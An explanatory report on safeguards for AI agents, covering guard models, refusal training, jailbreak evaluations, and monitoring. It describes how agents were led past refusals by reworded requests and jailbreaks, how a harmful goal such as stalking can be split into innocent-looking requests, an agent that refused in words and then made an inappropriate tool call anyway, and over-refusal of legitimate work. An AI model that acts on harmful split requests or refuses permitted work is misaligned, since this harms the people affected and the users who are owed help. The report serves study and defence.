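A developer can also replace the list, as Llama Guard's design allowed from the start. To help it follow an unfamiliar policy, Inan and colleagues sometimes added two to four examples for each category, including both unsafe examples and safe ones that look similar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable guard model from October 2025, goes further by reasoning through the developer's written policy before it gives a verdict. The developer sends the policy along with the text to check.

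For Red Hat's laptop agent, such a policy could allow looking up an employee's laptop but forbid opening several tickets for one person. That would fit the job far better than fourteen general categories with four switched off. The developer could also change the policy in an afternoon, without collecting examples or training a model.

The SingGuard Team objects that guards of this kind leave the definition of risk to whoever writes the policy, so there is no principled way to tell which risks that definition covers. The criticism is fair when a small company writes a five-line policy and stops there. But a long ready-made list can be just as misleading. The one at Red Hat had entries for elections but none for a flood of tickets. A sensible compromise is to keep a short fixed list of harms that no deployment should allow and to write a policy for everything specific to the agent's job.

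Even with better wording, a guard model may lack the facts it needs to apply the policy. A developer can write "block any penetration test outside the client's systems", but unless the software also gives the guard model a list of those systems, from a source the user can't edit, the model has to guess from how professional the user sounds. With the list, the check is fairly easy, and an ordinary program could do much of it by comparing addresses.

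### Which categories carry over

The category of sexual material involving children applies to agents almost unchanged, because the text or image is itself the harm and no customer can have permission to make it. *AILuminate* forbids responses that even describe such abuse, while for most other crimes it forbids only help and encouragement. OpenAI's moderation model can check images for self-harm, violence and general sexual content, but it checks for sexual content involving minors only in text. An agent that handles images therefore needs another check for this material.

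The weapons of mass destruction category carries over well to agents in clear cases. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a commercial AI agent how to make a nerve agent, so a classifier can block the request without knowing who sent it. MLCommons's definition covers creating such weapons, but an agent can also order ingredients and equipment, so the category needs to cover buying them too. For requests closer to ordinary biology and chemistry, a classifier does need to know who is asking.

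The fraud category fits what agents do only when the text reveals the deception. A chat-era classifier can recognise a request for an email that pretends to come from a bank. But an agent may open forty seller accounts under forty names without ever receiving an instruction that mentions deceiving anyone. Llama Guard 3 lists fraud, scams and money laundering among non-violent crimes, though much of that work consists of ordinary forms and payments with false details.

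Hate, threats and harassment remain useful categories for anything an agent writes or sends on its user's behalf. Whether an agent may handle private information or give specialized advice depends on its job, which the developer knows when setting it up. A hospital, for example, can decide once that its agent may discuss patients' medicines. It is harder to write rules for breaking into systems, deleting data and moving money, because whether these are allowed depends on the person and target each time. Neither a written policy nor a guard model can determine in advance whether the next server a security tester names belongs to the client.

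## Does refusal training carry over from answers to actions?

Refusal training changes the main model, which reads the whole session and chooses every action, whereas classifiers check an agent's work from outside. A model that reliably refused harmful work would protect every product built on it, including agents whose developers never set up a filter. But model developers first taught models to refuse in conversation, and an agent can do a lot of harm while writing very little.

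### How developers make refusal data

Refusal training data consists mainly of requests paired with the answers a developer wants. The developer starts from a written policy on what the model should decline, then gathers requests that break it. Staff and contractors write some of these, others come from real conversations, and language models generate many more. Each harmful request is paired with a refusal. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour's barking dog, the answer might refuse in a sentence and suggest talking to the neighbour.

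The simplest kind of training then makes that answer more likely. For each token of the answer, it tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the desired token. The loss is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Training adds up the losses over the whole answer and adjusts the model to lower the total. After enough pairs, the model also tends to decline harmful requests it has never seen. A later stage usually rewards the model for whole answers that people or an automated grader prefer, as with ChatGPT.

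A model trained only on refusals could get a low loss by declining anything that mentions poison. Developers therefore add harmless look-alikes to the training data, which share words or subject matter with the harmful requests but get a full answer. A question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs would be a good look-alike for the request above.

A small amount of data can change a model's behaviour. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made Meta's LLaMA substantially safer by adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, while teaching it to follow instructions. With too many safety examples, the model began to refuse harmless requests that looked like harmful ones.

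Developers still have to balance the risk of answering harmful requests against the risk of refusing harmless ones. On prompts seeking help with the most dangerous biology, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a safety score of 0.998, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use biology, the score rose from 0.911 to 0.970. But the score for not refusing harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If that score is the share of questions the model didn't wrongly refuse, wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

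### What the first agent tests found

Two studies in 2024 tested whether models kept refusing harmful requests once they had tools. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, with variations in wording that bring the total to 440. Each task requires several tool calls. A fraud task might require the agent to look up a victim and then send a message. The tools were simulated, so the researchers could record the model's calls without putting anyone at risk.

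They measured how often each model refused and gave each run a harm score for how much of the malicious task the agent completed. The refusal rate alone is often enough for a chat test, but an agent may accept a task and then fail at it, or complete three steps before refusing the fourth.

The models differed widely, even without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of tasks and had a harm score of 82%. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, refused 49% and scored 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% and scored 14%. With a known type of jailbreak, Claude's refusal rate fell to about 17% and its harm score rose to 69%. The jailbroken agents could still carry out tasks with many steps.

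The Claude result before the jailbreak shows that a model of that period could refuse most malicious agent tasks. Refusals evidently carried over better for some developers than for others. The figures don't show whether Anthropic had trained Claude on agent tasks or its chat training generalised better.

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave models requests for 100 harmful behaviours that a browser agent could carry out, testing the models both as chatbots and as agents. Models that refused in chat went ahead as agents. After people reworded the requests, an agent running on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and one running on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, attempted 63. These figures are for attempts, which won't always succeed.

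Part of the explanation may be that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A chatbot that has learned to open with an apology tends to continue with a refusal. An agent's first output may be an instruction to load a web page, so that habit has less chance to take effect. Agents also start from long prompts full of instructions about tools, which don't look much like the short requests in chat training data.

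Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the studies are still useful, mainly because they showed that a good refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of what the same model will do with a browser.

### Grading what the agent does

OpenAI had already moved from plain refusal training to safe completions for chat when it trained GPT-5. Because that method scores answers, it can reward partial help. To see how, suppose a grader gives each answer a mark from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, then multiplies them. These marks are invented:

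| Answer to a risky request | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safe general advice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A model trained on these marks would learn to give the general advice, because dangerous instructions earn nothing however useful they are.

Partial help also suits agents, because their tasks often have separable steps. Suppose a man asks an agent to draft a letter to his former partner about seeing their children and to find out where she has moved. The agent can draft the letter and decline to search for her address. A model that could only accept or refuse the whole request would either help him find her or leave him without the letter.

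A grader that reads only the agent's final message would miss most of the harm, just as an output filter would. OpenAI's agentic version of safe completions therefore tests the model's actions as well as its final message. The test conversations represent difficult cases from real use, including chats where the model can act through connected services. According to OpenAI, Astra is better than its predecessors at recognising harm in agentic requests and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra gives attack planning and fraud as examples.

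OpenAI's cybersecurity test now gives more weight to agent behaviour than to chat. Its test cases come from eight sources, three of them production chats and five agentic environments. Each run is scored from 0, for clearly disallowed, to 1, for safe and allowed. The final score averages the sources with equal weight, so agent behaviour accounts for five eighths of it. Three of the environments start from records of real cybersecurity traffic, which OpenAI considers much more realistic than its older, fully synthetic ones.

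Grading a whole trajectory is easier than acting safely during one, because the grader can look back after the agent has finished, while the agent has to decide before each tool call with only the information it has so far. If an agent starts testing what it believes is its user's website and learns on the tenth step that a stranger owns it, the safe course is to stop there, even though the first nine steps may have been reasonable. To teach a model this, developers have to train it on sessions in which the agent learns important facts partway through.

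### What a refusal rate of 91.5% measures

OpenAI's most prominent result for the model's own refusals comes from its cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI instructed attacker models, such as its automated red-teaming system GPT-Red, to write prompts that would get past the refusals of GPT models. The same test also covers biology and violence.

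| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

These results are for the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. An attacker would also have to get past those, so the 8.5% that Astra failed to refuse isn't the share of attacks that would succeed in Codex.

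The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also makes Astra's progress look larger than it would on ordinary malicious requests, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Sol's 5.8% in biology doesn't mean it helped with 94% of dangerous biology requests in real use. To check that Astra hadn't just learned the style of one attacker, OpenAI generated half the prompts in each category with an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data.

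Even on this hard set, a refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one prompt in twelve got through, and a determined person can try more than once. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of failing, the probability that the model would withstand ten in a row would be:

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

At 59%, the figure would be about 0.005. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a repeated idea will probably fail again, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will improve. OpenAI therefore runs a second test where an attacker adapts over several messages, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help on every attempt within a fixed limit. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from the ones in its training. For an agent that someone can leave running against another model all night, this test is probably more informative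 than the fixed prompts.

Refusal rates can also rise because a model refuses more of everything. OpenAI warns that some of the higher scores for GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the series, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. On its general safety tests, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, except for the small regression in biology.

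Some of the effect of refusal training shows up in tests that contain no attack. OpenAI gives its models 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.3%) and refused or only partly answered another 16. Counting those 16 as correct would raise its score to 90%. Holding back is desirable when a stranger asks, but OpenAI has to correct for it when measuring how dangerous its model could be.

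### Boundaries that depend on the account

For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra has a stricter refusal boundary that rules out most dual-use security work. Codex might help an ordinary user look for weaknesses in open-source software but refuse the same request from an account on the stricter setting. OpenAI also trained a stricter boundary for biology, where the model gives safe completions to a wider range of dual-use prompts. The model scored 0.977 for safe completion at that setting.

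An account's pattern of activity can make it higher risk, and OpenAI's examples include repeated attempts to chain exploits together and large-scale searches for vulnerabilities. In biology, the equivalent is repeated attempts to get practical assistance that the policy forbids. OpenAI has several possible responses, one of which is to move the account to a more restrictive configuration. It may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, which gives a wrongly suspected security professional a way to seek fuller access.

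Astra is also supposed to apply stricter rules when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. These cover sexual content, dangerous activities and age-restricted goods, among other subjects, and OpenAI built them into both the model's training and the systems around it. The rules matter more for an agent that can shop than for a chatbot, since the agent might buy the goods as well as discuss them.

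Account history can help tell a security tester from an attacker who sends the same request, because the attacker may have spent the previous week trying to break into unrelated companies. But a new account has no history to check, and an attacker who expects to be noticed can open one or use a stolen account. Relying on history can also lead the agent to refuse much of the legitimate security work it used to do for a student who practises break-ins on machines at home.

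Trusted accounts have limits too. Even with Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in an OpenAI test of arbitrary advanced cybersecurity work.

### Claude in Claude Code and on a computer

Anthropic tests its models separately as coding agents in Claude Code and as computer-use agents, which operate a desktop or browser. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped most often with dual-use and benign security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

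Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests in chat tests with a nearly final version of the Claude.ai system prompt. In Claude Code, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests, such as requests to create malware or software for monitoring people without their consent. As a computer-use agent, it refused about 82.6% of tasks involving surveillance, unauthorised data collection and other harms. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 refused fewer of the computer-use tasks than Haiku did.

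Haiku's failure rate was 15.7% in Claude Code, more than 50 times its 0.29% in chat. The whole gap can't be attributed to the tools, because the two tests used different requests and the chat test had the benefit of a system prompt. The chat test also counted any harmless response as a pass, which is a looser standard than refusal. A fair comparison would put the same requests to the same model in both settings, as Kumar and colleagues did in 2024. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a chat score of over 99% will hold when the model runs commands.

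Anthropic's newer models have moved in different directions. Haiku 5.5 refused a much larger share of malicious requests than Haiku 4.5, which refused 66.6% in Claude Code and 58.9% in computer use. It also helped with more permitted security work, such as analysing the results of penetration tests, and its rate of wrongful refusals in chat fell from 3.05% to 0.82%. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 moved the other way, towards helping. Better refusals don't always make a model less useful, although a developer can certainly improve refusals by giving up some usefulness, or the reverse.

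Older figures are hard to combine into a trend. According to *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test but did worse in Claude Code. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post that relays Anthropic's figures, gives scores on malicious computer-use tasks of 88.39% for Opus 4.5 and 88.34% for Opus 4.6. It gives Haiku 4.5 a score of 77.68%, far above the 58.9% that Anthropic reported for the same model alongside Haiku 5.5. The test or its scoring had probably changed, so the 88% scores don't show that the older Opus models were safer than Opus 5.5.

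How much a low refusal rate matters depends on what other safeguards are in place. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks on Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 and has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. A request for malware in Claude Code would therefore go through other checks even if Opus 5.5 didn't refuse it. Anthropic may have accepted a model that refuses less often partly for that reason, though it doesn't say so in its summary of the results.

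Surveillance and covert influence campaigns are more worrying. Neither is among the four subjects Anthropic lists for Opus 5.5's classifiers, so the model's own refusals probably matter more there. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was somewhat easier than Opus 5 to talk into helping with either over several messages. A version with reduced safety training was also better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic's offline monitoring may catch some of these users later, but it wouldn't prevent the first campaign.

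### What survives of the old data

The rules about what to refuse have carried over best from chat to agents. A rule against helping with malware applies whether the model explains how to write it, writes it or installs it. Anthropic's Claude Code tests use familiar categories of harm, but the model now has a computer on which to carry out harmful requests. Some rules have needed additions. For example, OpenAI says it updated its cybersecurity policy to account for the risks of advanced agents.

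The look-alike method is also still used, but the pairs are harder to write for agents. In chat, a developer can often make a harmful request harmless by changing a few words. A request for an agent to copy a customer database may be worded identically whether it is routine or criminal, because only the circumstances differ. A useful pair would need the same request with two different sets of files, network addresses and permissions. *AgentHarm* included harmless versions of its tasks in 2024, and OpenAI's environments built from real traffic can provide the surrounding detail.

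It is less clear what happened to the old examples. Safe completion would let a developer keep the harmful requests from 2022 and discard the refusals paired with them, because the grader scores whatever new answer the model produces. An old request for a bomb recipe still tests the model's judgement, but the short apology paired with it may be a poor example answer if the grader prefers a refusal with safe alternatives. Stored refusals are even less suitable when the model should complete five steps and stop before the sixth.

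In one disclosed case of reuse, the o3 version of Operator kept o3's existing safety training. For Astra's biology training, OpenAI lists synthetic, production and semi-synthetic examples based on threat scenarios, and for cybersecurity it describes the agentic environments it has added since GPT-5.5. It doesn't say whether it still uses refusal pairs from earlier models, or what share of its safety data comes from agent sessions. Anthropic's descriptions of the Fable 5 safeguards and its summary of the Opus 5.5 results don't include this information either.

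The old examples could still help even though they don't resemble agent work. People ask agents for threatening letters and bomb recipes in the same words they use with chatbots, and training on those requests may help the model recognise the same intentions in a longer task. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a small model, one with the old examples and one without, and give both the same malicious jobs in Claude Code or Codex. OpenAI and Anthropic report no such experiment for these models. Bianchi and colleagues varied the amount of safety data in 2023, but they tested only the model's answers.

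## What does checking one message at a time miss, and what covers the gap?

Refusal training, classifiers and harm categories all work best when a single request shows what the user wants. But a user can split a harmful job into requests that each look ordinary. Agents make this easier because they do the searching and the user only has to collect the answers.

### Five ordinary requests

Suppose a man wants to follow a woman who has stopped replying to him. In five separate requests over an afternoon, he asks a browser agent where she works, what hours she goes to the gym, what kind of car is in a photo she posted, which street she lives on, and which way she probably travels to work. The agent reads her public posts, a company's staff page and a map, and answers each request in a sentence or two, and he can work out from the answers where to wait for her.

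The table lists the evidence available to three kinds of check. The input classifier reads only the latest message, and the output classifier reads only the latest answer.

| Request | Input classifier | Output classifier | Whole-session check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer | A question a recruiter might ask | The name of a company | One fact about a private person |
| Her gym hours | A question a friend might ask | Two evenings and a time | Her workplace, plus a regular time and place |
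| Her car | A photo and a question about the model | A make and a colour | A way to recognise her in traffic |
| Her street | A request for an address | A street name | Her home, along with everything above |
| Her daily route | A request for directions | A few roads and a departure time | Where she will be, and when, every weekday |

The request for her street is the most likely to be flagged, because many harm taxonomies have a privacy category. But Red Hat switched that category off for its laptop agent after ordinary employee lookups kept triggering it, and a courier firm would probably do the same. The last request doesn't have to mention a person, since any commuter could ask for the quickest way from Mill Street to the station by 7:40.

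A check on the whole session can combine the evidence from five requests about the same woman. As a rough illustration, suppose one in 1,000 people who ask an agent about a private person intends harm, and each of these five requests is three times as common among them as among everyone else. Each request then triples the odds that the user intends harm. After one request, the odds are 3 to 999, or a probability of 0.3%. After five, they are 243 to 999, or about 20%.

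This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the requests as independent. A private investigator, or someone delivering court papers, might need all five answers for a lawful reason. Even if the 20% figure were right, four out of five people flagged would be innocent, so the result justifies a closer look but not much more.

The agent's own model also has access to the whole session, and a well-trained one might stop at the street. A safety test would have to continue to the fifth request to find out whether it does. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends testing longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

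A check within one session can usually get the text it needs, but Anthropic's classifiers on Opus 5.5 look for only four subjects, and stalking isn't one of them. If the man opens a new session for each request, even a perfect check of any one session would find only a single harmless question.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation, and their name for the stalker's version is aggregation leakage. Their definition has three conditions. The session as a whole breaks a policy, every turn looks safe when scored alone, and a score that takes the history into account would reveal the problem. In symbols, the last two are:

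max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < *τ* and max *G*(*t*ᵢ | earlier turns) ≥ *θ*

Here *g* scores one turn (a message and its answer), and *G* scores a turn in light of the earlier ones. The threshold for flagging a turn is *τ*, and the threshold for flagging a session is *θ*. On *g*, the stalker's five turns might score 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, all below a threshold of 0.5, while *G* gives the last turn 0.8.

One of the signals that Mishra and colleagues built for *G* keeps a running record of the names, places and other details that come up in a conversation, weighted by sensitivity. It seems well suited to catching the stalker, but it could rate harmless sessions as riskier than harmful ones. In their test, the harmless sessions were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software could find more names and places there than in the harmful sessions, which were about invented people.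 The number of facts is a poor guide to risk, since any biography contains more of them than a stalker needs. It would be better to check whether the person is private and what someone could do with the facts.

### Chat guards and agent guards on the same tests

An obvious fix is to give a guard model the whole session. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on guards built for chat and guards built for agents. In three test sets, each guard labelled completed agent sessions safe or unsafe. In two more, TS-Bench-Dojo and TS-Bench-Harm, each guard judged a single tool call before the call ran, given the session so far. The table shows F1 scores, and the first column of scores averages the three sets of completed sessions.

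| Guard | Built for | Completed sessions | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Chat | 15.7 | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | Chat | 19.1 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| ProGuard | Chat | 33.1 | 9.6 | 82.4 |
| Safiron | Agents | 49.8 | 56.5 | 34.2 |
| TS-Guard | Agents | 58.4 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| AgentDoG | Agents | 77.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| ShieldAgent | Agents | 79.4 | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| StepGuard | Agents | 83.3 | 93.0 | 75.2 |
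| GPT-5.4 | General use | 84.4 | 90.3 | 76.4 |

The three chat guards did badly on completed sessions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, scored 63.3 there, well above all three guards. Qwen3Guard scored zero on TS-Bench-Dojo because it didn't correctly flag any unsafe actions. Its accuracy there was still about 71%, presumably because most of the actions were safe and it let nearly everything through.

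On TS-Bench-Harm, however, the three chat guards beat every agent guard. This may be because the two tests cover different kinds of misuse. Judging by their names, TS-Bench-Harm draws on *AgentHarm*, the 2024 collection of malicious tasks, and TS-Bench-Dojo draws on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. If a user openly asks an agent to commit fraud, the request itself is harmful, and chat guards are trained to recognise such requests. In a prompt injection, the user's request is innocent, so a chat guard is unlikely to flag it.

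An average over agent tests mixes several threats, so it can make a chat guard look useless when it still catches blatantly harmful requests. But TS-Bench-Harm results give little evidence of whether a guard can catch a user who hides a harmful goal by splitting it into pieces.

StepGuard's training data came from an automated process that may help with the subtler cases. The process first generates a session that goes wrong at a known step. It then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent declines the risky action and another in which it notices the risk and finishes the job another way. Each group also includes a separate harmless session that uses the same tools. A guard trained on these groups can't succeed by learning that a payment tool is dangerous, because the tool appears in safe sessions too. Zheng and colleagues found that adding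 the harmless sessions raised the F1 score on TS-Bench-Harm from 69.2 to 75.2.

When the guards ran alongside a working agent on *AgentHarm* tasks, StepGuard cut the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4. But the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, a loss of about a quarter of the legitimate work it could do without a guard. No other guard had a clearly better balance. The problem was worst with AgentDoG, which in one comparison caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but classified only 26.5% of safe ones correctly. That would stop most agents from working at all.

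Agent guards looked weaker in another set of tests. Jiao and Anderson ran Llama Guard 3, a smaller Qwen3Guard and AgentDoG on six collections of agent sessions, and scored each guard by averaging its F1 for safe sessions and its F1 for unsafe ones. Across all six collections, AgentDoG averaged 62.3, Llama Guard 3 52.2 and Qwen3Guard 38.4. But on TraceSafe, where the risk may emerge only over several steps, AgentDoG scored 44.7, below Llama Guard 3's 48.6, although AgentDoG scored 92.7 on another collection, R-Judge.

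Jiao and Anderson's method reads a model's internal activations, and on TraceSafe it scored 77.5 or more after training on other sessions from the same collection. When they left TraceSafe out of training, no version built on Qwen3-4B scored above 48.3, which was level with Llama Guard 3. A guard's score on agent sessions seems to depend heavily on whether its developers trained it on similar ones. Companies should therefore test a guard on their own agents' sessions before relying on a published score.

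### Checking the words or checking the action

A developer can also move the check from the agent's text to its tool calls. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared the two approaches on 400 scenarios involving financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which scenarios were unsafe. Four models ran every scenario under four conditions, for 6,400 runs.

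In the text-only condition, the software scored what the model wrote and used the score to decide whether its tool calls could go ahead. The pre-action check examined the proposed call and its arguments, along with the user's prompt and the agent's reasoning. The last condition also sent blocked calls back to the agent so it could revise its plan. The table gives the percentage of unsafe actions that went through.

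| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Text-only check | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Pre-action check | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Pre-action check and revised plan | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Verma and colleagues emphasise that the pre-action check with revised plans reduced unsafe actions by a third, but their experiment offers no real evidence that it worked better or worse than the text-only check. They tested each result with a p value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the check made no difference. It was 0.027 for the pre-action check and 0.060 for the text-only check, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Results on either side of the cut-off don't show that the two checks differ, and the direct comparison between them gave a p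 value of 0.744.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For Claude, the text-only check let through about a third as many unsafe actions as the pre-action check. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the tool call either, so its text is a good guide to its actions. For the other three models, text was a weak guide. GPT-5.3, which OpenAI designed for coding agents, remained the least safe under every condition, even though its written answers had scored better than GPT-5.2's earlier in the study.

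Nearly all the unsafe actions came from agents that hadn't refused. Without a guard, an agent refused in words and acted anyway only once, though people often worry about this. Claude refused to open up the permissions on a system's password file, then called the tool with slightly tighter permissions that were still inappropriate.

Neither check interfered much with the agents' work. The agents completed about 70% of tasks with or without a guard, and each check wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless actions. But Verma and colleagues were testing their own product, and the password-file case suggests that some scenarios are about carelessness rather than malicious users. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about misuse, though they do count against the assumption that text checks have become pointless for agents.

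### Whole conversations without tools

The best result for a chat-era guard comes from tests on conversations in which the user escalates gradually. Mishra and colleagues collected 750 such conversations, written by people trying to get round a model's safeguards, and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Every conversation had three user messages. The researchers measured each guard by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect guard 1.

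Qwen3Guard, a ready-made guard, scored 0.997 in a version with only 0.6 billion parameters. The detector that Mishra and colleagues designed for this purpose scored 0.919, which is respectable on human-written attacks because it was trained only on artificial conversations. The smallest Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

Qwen3Guard's success is compatible with its poor results on agent sessions, because here it could read the whole conversation and the harm was in what people wrote. For a chatbot, giving an existing guard the full transcript may be enough. The test may also have been fairly easy, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and a guard could have told them apart partly by style or subject. Mishra and colleagues had rejected a simpler version of the test for a similar reason. In that version, every harmful conversation had three user messages and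 every harmless one had a single message, so software that only counted messages would have scored perfectly.

The stalker's five requests are harder to detect because none of them escalates. The users in this test pushed towards something forbidden, which left traces in their wording.

### Thirty days of records

A guard can compare sessions only if they have been stored. In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and began keeping all customer data from them for 30 days.

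Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites misuse spread across sessions and accounts, and stolen login details, as reasons to look beyond single messages. If a thief uses a hospital's access key, each request may look like ordinary hospital work, and only a change in the pattern of requests reveals the theft. In one operation that Anthropic documented in September, hackers targeted about 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security, their agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

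Anthropic admitted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", Business Standard reports. It also saw a risk to its business, particularly if competitors didn't follow. Customers did complain on social media.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that large companies objected to storing records with Anthropic because it added another trusted data vendor, which required them to notify their customers and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. They accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but insisted that their own staff, who already had clearance, do it.

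Anthropic argues that it needs to store data for a meaningful period, but it hasn't shown that 30 days is the right length. A patient attacker could work around any fixed limit. If the stalker asked one question every two weeks, no 30-day window would contain more than three of the five questions.

### Records in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on 1 September and opened in beta on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, but customers can hold the records themselves, under encryption keys they control. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks.

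If a scan finds something, the system creates a "Safety Case", which includes the category of harm, the status of the case and identifiers for the flagged transcripts, but not the prompts or answers. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata but can't read the conversations.

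For example, suppose a thief steals a bank's access key and uses it at night to look for weaknesses in other companies' systems. The bank's staff can compare the flagged activity with their work schedules and quickly see that no employee was responsible. Anthropic's reviewers would have to ask the bank.

The arrangement works much less well when the customer is doing the harm. A front company set up to run scams would receive the alert about its own scam. Anthropic could still act on the metadata, but it would have to rely on the customer's account of what the conversations contained. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which probably keeps out many such customers but doesn't protect against a dishonest one that qualifies.

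The arrangement's coverage is also limited. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that it applies to requests through Anthropic's Messages API but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions in Claude Managed Agents, which companies can use to run their agents.

Anthropic's monitoring looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. An employee who used a company agent to track a former partner might not match any of these patterns. The company could search its own logs for that if it kept readable ones. Exame reports that the records stored for Anthropic's monitoring are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly.

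Between the announcement and the beta, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For nearly three months, it used only the older request-by-request screening for those customers, though it had said these models needed more. Anthropic evidently valued the customers enough to accept the gap. Ordinary subscribers had no such option and are still subject to the June rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

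OpenAI, which already looks for harmful work split across accounts and sessions, faced the same conflict with business customers. In August it began testing Private Safety Processing with a few of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or have OpenAI store it under keys they control.

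OpenAI is also running early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its systems process them. Any classifier or monitor would then have to run inside the same sealed environment, and its designers would have few chances to find out what caused a false alarm.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Stored records make it possible to look for patterns, but someone still has to decide which conversations to examine. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to have Claude do the first sorting.

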